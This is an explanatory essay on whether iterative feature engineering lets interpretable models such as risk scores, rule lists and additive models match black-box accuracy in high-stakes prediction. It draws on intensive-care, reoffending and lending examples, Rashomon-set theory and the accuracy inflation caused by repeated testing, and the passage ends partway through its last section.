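# Iterative feature engineering as an alternative to black-box models in high-stakes prediction: its accuracy and its cost

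## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Iterative feature engineering is a way of building a statistical model that makes predictions about people or machines. Analysts fit a model simple enough to read, review it with someone who knows the field, change its inputs to fix what looks wrong, and fit it again. Its advocates recommend it for high-stakes decisions, such as those about medical treatment, bail, lending and power-network maintenance, where many organisations now use models that nobody can read. They hold that after enough of this work the readable model predicts as well as the unreadable one, though they grant that the work takes time and expertise.

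### Predicting death in intensive care

Hospitals estimate intensive care patients' risk of dying, partly to decide where to send staff and equipment. Analysts build a model for this by running an algorithm on the records of past patients. The algorithm searches for a rule that links what staff recorded early in a patient's stay to whether the patient later died. This rule is the model, and analysts call the search fitting or training.

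A scoring system is a model that adds whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, fitted such a model to the records of 30,238 patients. One version, which fits on a card, gives points for each of 15 facts about the patient: a patient over 80 gets 13 points, one aged 45 or under gets none, and a patient on a ventilator gets 9. A total of 32 points means a 2.1% risk of death, and 67 points means 50%.

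Each of the 15 facts is a feature, an input variable that analysts give to the model. Some features, like age, come straight from the record. Others must be computed. For example, a monitor produces a long series of blood pressure readings, and the card uses only the lowest one from the first 24 hours. Feature engineering is the work of creating, correcting, combining and discarding features before fitting a model. The data here are tabular, with one row per patient and one column per feature, and each column has its own meaning. Arguments about tables do not carry over easily to images, because a single pixel in an X-ray has no meaning of its own.

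The card is an interpretable model, meaning that its makers restricted its form so that people can follow how it turns features into a prediction. Additive models, which sum one curve per feature, are also common. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. The most accurate models in the hospital study were random forests (averages of many decision trees), which are black boxes in the first sense. They had about a million parameters, while the scoring systems had at most 82. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box in the second sense. Rudin thinks its formula would be readable if the company published it. The dispute over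 accuracy concerns complicated models, since keeping a model secret does not make it more accurate.

To measure accuracy, analysts set some cases aside before they start and test the finished model on this held-out data. A model tested on the cases it was fitted to could score well merely by matching chance patterns in them. Held-out data gives less protection if analysts keep changing the features until the held-out score rises, because they are then fitting the model to the held-out cases too. Iterative feature engineering is prone to this problem because it consists of repeated rounds.

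Google Research's *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records* describes the AUC (area under the curve) as the most common way to assess accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The 15-feature card scored 0.836 on held-out patients from its own database and 0.859 on patients from other hospitals. But the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Zhu and colleagues also tested an older hospital score, SAPS II, which reached a respectable 0.795 while predicting about twice as many deaths as occurred.

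A high AUC can also be misleading because of leakage, which happens when a model is tested with information it would not have in use. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*) predicted hospital deaths from billing codes alone, which hospitals finalise only after the patient has left. A simple logistic regression had an AUC of 0.976, and two more complex algorithms had AUCs of 0.971 and 0.973. Among the strongest predictors were the codes for brain death and palliative care. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered, and all three models were useless at the bedside because they relied on codes that were not yet final. Of 92 published studies that predicted events within a single hospital stay, 37 had used such codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise checking with clinicians when each feature becomes known. This check is also part of feature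 engineering, and dropping the features that come too late will often lower the measured accuracy while making the model better in use.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin, who also co-wrote the hospital study, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. She argues that on data with meaningful features, complex algorithms (deep neural networks, random forests, boosted decision trees) often do no better than simple ones, such as logistic regression or a short list of if-then rules, once analysts have prepared the data properly. Adjusting the settings of one algorithm can change the result more than switching to another. She suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the differences, because reviewers tend to reject papers that report small gains, which gives researchers reason to choose favourable datasets and tune the competing methods badly. She agrees, however,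 that the choice of algorithm matters for raw pixels and sound.

In one of her examples, three rules about age, sex and past offences matched COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This is good evidence that courts need not buy a secret formula. It is weaker evidence that they don't need a complex one, because she thinks COMPAS's formula is itself simple. But she also cites studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

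Most comparisons run several algorithms on one fixed dataset. Rudin says nobody works that way on a real problem. In her account, analysts look at the results, discover that something is wrong with the data or their assumptions, process the data differently and try again. If a readable model helps them see what is wrong, it can gain more accuracy over several rounds than it lost to the black box in the first. Interpretability then raises accuracy instead of reducing it. She draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a static dataset, while re-examining and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

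These three claims differ in strength and need different evidence. One good counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a trade-off is inevitable. Showing that complex models seldom beat simple ones on meaningful features takes comparisons across many datasets. Testing whether reading a model raises its accuracy requires measuring how much the rounds of feature engineering themselves added. A tie between two algorithms on a fixed table supports the second claim but doesn't test the third.

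Rudin's main example of the opposing belief is a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed it to researchers applying for funding from a new program. The chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate method and decision trees as the most explainable. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She also sees no reason to assume a single static dataset when real analysis is iterative.

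The slide labels the chart "notional", so DARPA did not present it as a measurement. Gunning and Aha also call it a notional graph in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. But they use it to illustrate "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and they write that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. Her criticism is correct in that the chart expresses an expectation, but that expectation could still be right even though it lacked data in 2016.

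Rudin allows that some field may exist where a high-stakes decision requires a complete black box, but writes that she has not yet met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. She has long experience as a practitioner, but her research consists of building the alternative. She and her colleagues repeated the position in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), while conceding that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. The hospital study supports that concession. On held-out patients from the original database, the AUC was 0.813 with 10 features, 0.836 with 15 and 0.858 with 40. A card short enough to use from memory loses some accuracy, even when a somewhat longer one comes close to a black box.

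Rudin also writes, though this gets less attention, that interpretable models can take significant effort, in both computation and domain expertise. Restricting a model's form makes a good one harder to find, sometimes much harder. Someone who knows the field has to help decide what counts as interpretable there and what the features should be. Fitting a black box is much easier if the data are already clean and complete, and many organisations have no analysts trained to do anything else. Rudin judges that when the stakes are high, analyst time and computer time cost less than a flawed or overly complicated model, but she gives no figures for either cost.

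In the hospital case, fitting took at most two hours on a laptop, so the computing cost looks modest. That cost does recur across problems, though. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, reports significantly longer training times for models that explicitly optimise for having few parts. Skilled people probably cost more than the computing.

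### The case for complex models

Black-box models may find patterns that people miss, and they spare people the labour of looking. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) sought both advantages in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*. They noted that published models built on hospital records used a median of only 27 variables, and that analysts had to assemble a new dataset by hand for each new prediction task. They instead fed whole records from 216,221 hospital stays into deep neural networks, including clinicians' free-text notes at one of two hospital systems, and let training determine what mattered. For predictions of in-hospital death made 24 hours after admission, the networks scored AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93 at the two hospital systems, while a logistic regression on 28 chosen factors scored 0.85 and 0.86. At the same sensitivity, the networks would have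 raised about half as many false alarms.

Rajkomar and colleagues saw the novelty of their work less in the higher scores than in reaching them without an expert choosing the variables. That is a serious advantage for a hospital that wants to predict twenty outcomes and has one analyst. They acknowledge, however, that developing their methods still required specialised skills and heavy computation.

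Rudin replies that if a hidden pattern is strong enough to help a black box, an interpretable model might find and use it too. She adds that this depends on the researcher's ability to build a model that is flexible enough to fit the data but still readable. Her reply therefore relies on a skill that she says many organisations lack.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, are more cautious. Restricting a model's form leaves fewer models to choose from, which can lower accuracy, and they think restricted models suit problems where the underlying relationship is fairly simple. They agree that interpretation can improve features and thereby accuracy, and they too describe analysis as a loop. But in their scheme an analyst can also interpret a black box after fitting it, using separate tools that summarise its behaviour. If those tools reveal faulty features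 just as well, the rounds of feature engineering do not need a readable model. Rudin argues that they do not reveal faults as well, because such summaries are never fully faithful to the original model and give the analyst two models to troubleshoot. This disagreement is empirical, but comparing final scores will not resolve it.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the existence of a trade-off as contentious in the literature. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, which is some evidence against Rudin's claim.

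### Separating the features from the model

Much of the disagreement comes from studies that change both the model and the features at once, or change only one of them. A four-way comparison solves this by testing a simple and a complex model, each on raw and on engineered features. The AUCs below are invented to show how it works.

| | Raw features | Engineered features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | 0.80 | 0.86 |
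| Black-box model | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The black box leads the simple model by 0.05 on raw features but by only 0.01 after feature engineering, which added 0.06 to the simple model and 0.02 to the black box. A researcher who compared the models only on raw features would report that interpretability substantially reduces accuracy. One who compared the simple model on engineered features with the black box on raw features would find the simple model ahead by 0.01 and might credit its simplicity, even though the black box is more accurate when both use the engineered features.

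The comparison needs all four cells. Testing the black box on engineered features shows whether it pulls ahead again when it has them too. Its result on raw features, 0.85 without any feature work, is the figure a hospital short of analysts most needs. The simple model's result on raw features is needed to interpret the near-tie on engineered features, which could mean that feature work closed a gap or that there was never a gap to close. The simple model on engineered features is the test of the advocates' proposal.

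The main comparison by Rajkomar and colleagues sets a simple model on selected features against a complex one on nearly everything in the record. The gap of 0.07 to 0.10 is large, but it could come from the complex model, the extra information, or both. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, varied the features given to complex models. They ran the models on data from ten prediction competitions, first with standard preparation and then with features that expert competitors had devised. With the expert features, the differences between models shrank and their ranking changed considerably. The study did not test a simple model, so it doesn't show whether one would have caught up as well.

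Results for all four cells would still not show where the engineered features came from. An expert may have found them by reading the simple model, by probing the black box, or by already knowing the field. Only the first route supports the claim that interpretability raises accuracy, so a full test also has to record what people saw in the model in each round, what they altered, and how the held-out score changed.

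The claim raises three questions that need separate answers. Accuracy is whether the readable model predicts as well as the black box on cases that weren't used to build it. Understanding is whether people can follow the model and catch its errors, which a short formula makes easier but does not guarantee. Cost is how many hours it takes to build the model, and what kind of expert has to spend them. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. To apply that rule, somebody must first try to build the interpretable model. Her weaker proposal would give that work to organisations that introduce black boxes, by requiring them to report how accurate interpretable methods were.

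## How one round of feature work is done

In each round, an analyst fits a model, inspects it for anything odd and questions a domain expert, such as a doctor or an engineer. The analyst then changes the features or the data, fits the model again and compares the two versions. Finally, the analyst and the expert decide whether to stop.

### Two rounds on invented data

In this invented example, a hospital has records of six patients, with the potassium level in their blood and whether they lived.

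| Potassium | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | died | died | survived | survived | died | died |
| Distance from 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The analyst first fits the simplest possible model, a single cut-off on potassium. The best cut-off gets 4 of 6 patients right, for example by predicting death above 5, which is no better than predicting death for everybody.

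Next the analyst inspects the errors. A cut-off at 5 misses the two patients with the lowest potassium, and a cut-off at 3.5 misses the two with the highest. Moving the cut-off only moves the errors to the other end of the scale, so a single cut-off is probably the wrong kind of rule.

The analyst takes this to a doctor, who says that both extremes are dangerous and that a healthy level is around 4.2. The analyst computes a new feature, the distance from 4.2, and fits again. A cut-off of 1 on the new feature classifies all six patients correctly. This proves very little, because there are only six patients and the analyst has already studied them. A real comparison would use held-out patients.

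The doctor's advice helped because the analyst had allowed the model only one cut-off. A distance above 1 means potassium below 3.2 or above 5.2, so a model with two cut-offs could have found the pattern in the raw numbers, and a black box trained on enough patients would have found it too. The new feature lets a simpler model, with one cut-off, capture the same pattern, and the doctor's reasoning gives some grounds to expect it in future patients.

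In the second round, the analyst adds more records, and patients with a recorded potassium level of 0, which no living person can have, appear to be at the highest risk. The expert explains that doctors ordered no test for patients who looked well, and that the hospital's software stores an empty field as 0. The analyst adds a feature called "not measured" and sets the distance to 0 for these patients, so that the false potassium value no longer affects their estimated risk. After refitting, the model bases its estimate for untested patients on the outcomes of untested patients in the records. The feature works only as long as doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way.

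No formula determines when to stop, but it is reasonable to stop when the held-out score has levelled off, the expert has no objections left, or the money has run out. The held-out score becomes less reliable each time it is used to choose features, so a careful analyst sets aside a separate group of patients and tests on it only once, at the end.

Teams divide the work differently. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe two video-call sessions. In one, a physician discussed a model with three researchers and made the changes. In the other, a machine learning researcher made the changes while a physician and two colleagues advised. They also interviewed seven data scientists who build such models. One drops features after talking to physicians, and another works at a firm where the legal compliance team decides which features stay.

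A round of feature work goes from data preparation to evaluation and back. This loop is older than the dispute about interpretability, and Rudin points to two formal descriptions of data analysis that require it. KDD (knowledge discovery in databases), from 1996, starts with selecting, cleaning and transforming data, then moves on to searching for patterns and interpreting them. CRISP-DM, an industry guide from 2000, divides a project into business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Both let analysts return to earlier steps, and neither prescribes a particular kind of model.

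### Missing values in real hospital data

Missing measurements cause the same trouble in real data. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) examined a pneumonia dataset in which 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate and a 0 in its place. An additive model trained on the data predicted the lowest risk for these patients, because staff had mostly left out normal readings. The data contained no heart rates between 38 and 125, and the model assigned that range a raised risk, so a hospital that entered a patient's normal heart rate would have got a prediction that was too high. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. A black-box model would probably have made the same mistake, but in the additive model it was visible as a strange flat stretch in the curve for heart rate.

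A second case is harder to repair. In a set of intensive care records, 60% of patients lacked a measurement of how well their lungs supply oxygen to the blood, usually because they were breathing well. The dataset used the average, 323.6, in place of each missing value. The risk curve dropped sharply there because most patients with that value were healthy. Patients with a measured value near 323 were in real danger, but the model gave them the same low risk. No adjustment to the curve can suit both groups, so the analyst has to go back to the data and give missing values a separate code. More advanced methods of filling in missing values distorted the curve over a wider range.

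The fault barely lowered the model's measured accuracy, because the low prediction was right for the 60% who had no reading. An analyst who checked only the held-out score would have had no reason to look for the fault.

### Three forms that people can inspect

How much an analyst can see depends on the form of the model. Two formulas describe a scoring system such as the intensive care card, with *x* for the features and *b* for their points:

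score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose these points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that chooses them from data by making this sum as small as possible:

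average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + C × (number of features used)

Here *y* is +1 for patients who had the outcome and −1 for the rest. The first term is large when the model gives a high probability to the wrong outcome. The second adds a penalty *C* for every feature, which keeps the card short. The expert can also impose conditions, such as a maximum of ten features, or a predicted risk of at least 90% for a particular group. An expert's answer in a round can thus become a condition on the model instead of a new feature.

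A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies to a case decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced an algorithm called CORELS, which produced the three-rule list that matched COMPAS. It minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, a further rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. In the potassium example, the error plus penalty for one rule on raw potassium is 2/6 + 0.01, or about 0.34. For two rules, one for each extreme, it is 0.02. With the distance feature, a single rule is enough, and the total falls to 0.01. A good feature replaces rules that the model would otherwise need, which is why feature engineering helps short models most.

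Additive models give every feature a curve *f* in place of a fixed number of points:

log(risk / (1 − risk)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The analyst can plot each curve and ask the expert whether its shape makes sense. Chen and colleagues used explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. These curves can jump suddenly, so they are good at exposing faults like the drop at 323. The model can also include a few pairs of features, each shown as a heat map. It could fit a U-shaped curve to raw potassium, so it would not need the distance feature. The amount of feature engineering a problem needs therefore depends partly on the type of model.

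### Why short models are hard to find

In ordinary logistic regression the weights can take any value, so the algorithm can improve the fit gradually through small changes. When the weights must be whole-number points and the number of features is limited, it has to search among separate combinations instead. There are 658,008 ways to choose 5 features out of 40. If each can have any whole number of points from −5 to 5 except 0, there are about 66 billion possible cards. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without the time growing explosively as the number of features rises.

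Rounding the weights of a logistic regression to get whole-number points can distort the model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Three features vanish, and the strongest counts the same as each of the next two. Multiplying the weights by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which keeps the proportions much better. The FasterRisk algorithm tries about 20 such multipliers and rounds one weight at a time, choosing whichever step harms the fit least. It divides the score by the multiplier when converting points into risk, so the user still adds small whole numbers.

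CORELS and RiskSLIM search more thoroughly. CORELS calculates the best score that any extension of an unfinished rule list could reach. If that is worse than the score of the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When nothing remains to check, it has proved that no other list scores better under its objective. RiskSLIM offers a similar proof. Such a proof is useful in a round of feature work because, if the best possible model is still poor, the analyst knows that the algorithm's search isn't the cause and can turn to the features, the data or the conditions the expert imposed.

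Proving that a model is the best possible can take a long time. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, RiskSLIM came close to the best solution in 9 minutes but needed 234 to reach it. In tests by Liu and colleagues on reoffending data, RiskSLIM hit a 15-minute limit for every model with more than two features. Their algorithm finishes within minutes, but its search is approximate and provides no such proof. For work with an expert in the room, speed probably matters more than having this proof.

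FasterRisk also returns many good models instead of one. Two of its five-feature cards for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test data. One used an oval shape as a feature, and the other used a second age threshold instead. Their results differ little, so a radiologist can use their own knowledge to choose between them.

### Features that people can understand

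Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are only as interpretable as their features. They worked with social workers who use a risk score from 1 to 20 to screen reports of child abuse. The score came from a linear model, a type usually considered easy to interpret, but its more than 400 handmade features caused most of the confusion and distrust. They drew on this field and four others to list properties that users may need features to have, including the following:

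| Property | What it requires | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that users know | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing users would choose | "role of child is sibling is FALSE" |
| Understandable | A real quantity that users can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to expect a link with the outcome | Missing birth dates of the parents |
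| Trackable | A path back to the original data | A filled-in average without a label |
| Simulatable | Enough detail to recompute the value | "Test grade over time" |

The distance from 4.2 does well on this list because a doctor can work it out mentally and knows why it matters. The missing birth dates fail because they substantially lowered the predicted risk in the child abuse model, yet one expert could not imagine why they would protect a child. A feature like that may improve accuracy on held-out data while reflecting only how offices keep their files, so it is a natural starting point for another round.

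Feature engineering can also make a model harder to understand. *FeatureEnVi* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2021) presents software for engineering the features of XGBoost, a popular algorithm that builds black-box models from many decision trees. Users can add, subtract, multiply or divide features, or take logarithms and powers, while they watch the accuracy. A few of these simple steps could produce a feature such as the logarithm of potassium divided by sodium, multiplied by age squared. A scoring system with five such features would fit on a card but be unreadable. Studies of interpretability often count a model's parameters, which would not reveal this problem.

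Zytek and colleagues recommend undoing such transformations before showing a model to its users, and choosing categories with a real meaning. The social workers relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager, which follow a child's development and were more useful to them than groups of equal width would have been. The list is based on experience, since almost nobody has tested these properties. Of 106 papers that mention interpretable features, only 30 gave any definition and only one measured interpretability with users.

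Images, text and signals raise a further difficulty, because their raw inputs are pixels, words or single readings, while experts look at larger things, as a surgeon looks at organs. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software can find the features that experts use, which it defines as groups of raw inputs. When experts have marked the correct groups, a proposed group's score is its overlap with the best-matching one, divided by the size of the two combined. If a proposed group of 100 pixels shares 50 with an organ of 100 pixels, it scores 50/150, or 0.33. Each pixel then gets the average score of the proposed groups that contain it, or 0 if there are none, and the final score is the average over all pixels. Existing methods scored poorly on six datasets from medicine, psychology and cosmology. Experts therefore still have to supply such features, which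 Jin and colleagues describe as expensive and laborious to mark by hand.

### Editing the model directly

An expert who objects to a curve can also have it redrawn. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that shows an additive model's curves in a web browser. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or remove the feature's effect. Each edit changes the predictions immediately, without refitting the model or changing the data.

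A physician edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, built from the records of 26,564 patients, predicted a dip in risk for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, which made no physiological sense. The physician suspected that doctors wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down before they treat for sepsis, and flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were. The physician also raised the predicted risk at very low blood pressures, even though most such readings were probably errors, because they preferred false alarms to missed cases. This second edit was a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and data could not have shown it to be right or wrong.

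Held-out data are a weak check on edits in general. Wang and colleagues also edited a pneumonia model that gave people over 100 a surprisingly low risk. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, because the edit affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample. And if a dip exists because of how doctors treated past patients, it will also appear in held-out records from the same hospital, so the unedited model will score better. Chen and colleagues argue that an edit may improve accuracy in use even when it does not improve the held-out score. That is plausible, but the main evidence at the time of editing is then the expert's opinion.

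Experts also disagree about whether to edit a model. The seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment that gave slightly lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them because they thought people should not get lower scores for having no debt. Another would not edit the curve without asking finance experts.

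The tool shows how each edit affects accuracy in different groups, keeps a history of edits with the reasons for them, and lets users undo any edit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards cannot rule out overfitting, harmful bias or deliberate manipulation.

There is still little evidence on whether edits help. *IDEA* (2026) reports a test on a system that turns a language model's judgements into a weighted set of named factors. Experts removed or added factors in 100 cases that the system had got wrong, which corrected 38 of them. Equivalent feedback, given to a language model as written instructions, corrected 12. But the test included only wrong predictions, so it could not detect edits that make correct ones wrong.

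Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, measured harm from editing in an experiment with 43 students who worked on income, house prices and heart disease. They split each dataset into two populations that followed different patterns, trained the AI on the first and taught the students a rule from the second. On the first population, the unedited model was right 78.9% of the time, and models that students had edited by hand were right 59.8% of the time. On the second, the edited models were right 71.4% of the time and the unedited model 49.5%, although this gain varied greatly between tasks and the overall effect was not statistically significant. When an algorithm helped to refine the students' rules, accuracy was 69.9% on the first population and 75.7% on the second. The students were not experts, and the researchers had created the mismatch on purpose. Still, the same kind of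 edit helped or harmed depending on whether the editor's belief fitted the population the model was used on, and an expert trained at one hospital may hold beliefs that don't fit the patients of another.

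## What theory predicts about simple models and repeated rounds

Feature engineering can make a readable model as accurate as a black box only if an accurate readable model exists for the problem. Several theorems give conditions under which such a model probably exists, but they treat the features as fixed. Other statistical arguments concern how much a new feature can add and how much repeated testing inflates the measured accuracy.

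### Many models that are almost equally good

On many datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin of the best, where loss measures how wrong the predictions are:

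Rashomon set = all models *f* in *F* with L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + θ

*F* is the family of models being considered, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. L(*f*) is the loss of model *f* on the training data, *f*\* is the model in the family with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin. For example, if the loss is the share of misclassified cases, the best model gets 20% wrong, and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that gets at most 21% wrong. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as a typical margin.

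Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The first version of their argument treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 has at least a 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156. They admit that the random sample is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models that way.

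Their second version relies on two conditions instead of chance. Every good complex model must have a simple model that gives similar predictions, and similar predictions must have similar losses. Under these conditions, if the Rashomon set is wide enough to hold several separate regions of a certain size, each region contains at least one simple model. The first condition is often realistic when there is one feature. For example, if a risk curve rises from 0 to 1, five flat steps can approximate it with an error of at most 0.1.

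The first condition becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows. For a function of *d* features, halving the error guaranteed by one of the paper's approximation results takes 2^*d* times as many flat pieces, which is 1,024 times as many for ten features. A family of models that can approximate every complex model may therefore consist largely of models too big to read. The second condition excludes a plain count of misclassified cases, because a tiny change in a predicted risk can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

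An analyst also cannot use the theorems to prove that a good simple model exists for a particular hospital. The relevant Rashomon set depends on loss on future patients, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute it. They suggest looking for an indirect sign instead. If several different algorithms reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the set may be large, and the harder search for a simple model is probably worthwhile. Even then, the theorems show only that a model exists, and finding it can take a very long time.

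Even a small margin can let a useless model into the set. Suppose 5% of patients die and the best model is right 96% of the time. A rule that predicts survival for everyone is right 95% of the time, so a margin of one percentage point would include it. "Simple" in these theorems means that the model comes from a smaller or less flexible family, and a doctor may still be unable to follow it.

### Why noise favours simple models

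Large Rashomon sets are common in data about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the features do not explain. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows on the day of his release.

One way noise helps simple models is by narrowing the gap between their error rates and those of complex models. Suppose a complex model misclassifies 10% of cases and a simple one 14%, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. Each model is now wrong where it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or where it was right and the outcome changed. The error rates become 26% for the complex model and 28.4% for the simple one. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, so if the Rashomon set has a margin of 3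 points, the simple model was outside it before and is now inside.

The paper also describes a longer path from noise to simpler models, which depends on the analyst's decisions. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case, so accuracy on the training data becomes a worse guide to accuracy on new data. The analyst notices this in cross-validation, where each part of the data is held out in turn, and switches to a simpler family of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in a simpler family is good, and the analyst may find an even simpler one among them.

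Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved that noise increases the variance of the loss and that, under certain assumptions, shallower trees have a larger share of good models. They also measured this share on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex. When they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They concede that the link between noise and large sets of good models, called Rashomon sets, rests mostly on experiments like these rather than on tight mathematical bounds.

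Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, goes further and argues that neural networks have made no headway on noisy problems "because they can't". She says they dominate work on images and language because those problems have almost no noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Her claim requires enough noise and a simple family of models that can approximate the complex one. Plain linear models often cannot approximate the complex family. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can reproduce that curve, unlike a straight line.

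The amount of noise depends on the features, so "can't" is still too strong. An arrest looks more random to an analyst who knows only a person's age than to one who also knows the person's criminal record. Rajkomar and colleagues gave their logistic regression only 28 features from the hospital record. From a large Rashomon set on those 28, we would learn that many models use them about equally well, but not how much a complex model could gain from the rest of the record.

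### What a new feature can add

A feature computed from existing columns adds no information about the outcome. Anyone who knows a patient's potassium level can work out its distance from 4.2, so being told the distance cannot improve the best possible estimate of the patient's risk. If *x* stands for the existing columns and *g* for any calculation on them, then

P(outcome given *x* and *g*(*x*)) = P(outcome given *x*)

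With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model could learn whatever the computed feature expresses. Experts can still help because hospitals have limited data.

Suppose a table records ten yes-or-no risk factors for 10,000 patients, and a doctor says that only the number of risk factors a patient has matters. The ten columns have 1,024 possible combinations, so a model that estimates the risk for each combination separately has an average of about 10 patients per combination. If the true risk is 20%, an estimate from 10 patients has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of about 13 percentage points. The doctor's count has only 11 possible values, from 0 to 10, so there are an average of about 900 patients per value. An estimate from 900 patients has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

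With a million patients, the error of the model that uses all the combinations also falls to 1.3 points, so the doctor's count no longer has an advantage. If one factor matters slightly more than the others, the count is now the worse choice, because adding patients does not remove the error caused by weighting the factors equally. Real black boxes do not treat every combination separately, so they need less data than this example suggests.

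The advantage of computed features should therefore shrink as the number of cases grows. It should also be smaller if the algorithm finds the pattern easily or has already learned similar patterns from other tables. It should last longest when the outcome is rare, since 10,000 patients with a 1% death rate provide only 100 deaths to learn from. A simple model may need the computed feature even with unlimited data, as the model with a single cut-off on potassium did.

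Experts can also correct errors and bring in facts from outside the table. Extra rows cannot replace this help, so its benefit need not shrink as the table grows. For example, if a table doesn't record when each billing code was entered, adding more patients won't show that the hospital finalises its codes after the patient has left. Rudin reports that interpreting the results of the New York power-grid project exposed false assumptions about how the data had been produced. An engineer may also know of another database that contains a useful column.

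But the black box can also use a corrected or added column, so the column may raise both models' accuracy and leave the gap between them unchanged.

### How repeated testing inflates accuracy

Suppose an analyst has a model that is right 80% of the time and tries 50 new versions of its features, none of which changes the model's true accuracy. The analyst tests each version on the same 1,000 held-out cases and keeps the one with the highest score.

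The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors of the 50 versions were independent, the best would on average score about 2.25 standard errors above the truth. It would appear to be 82.8% accurate, and the analyst would report an improvement of 2.8 points that does not exist. The same calculation gives the following average gains from luck, in percentage points:

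| Useless versions tried | 1,000 held-out cases | 10,000 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
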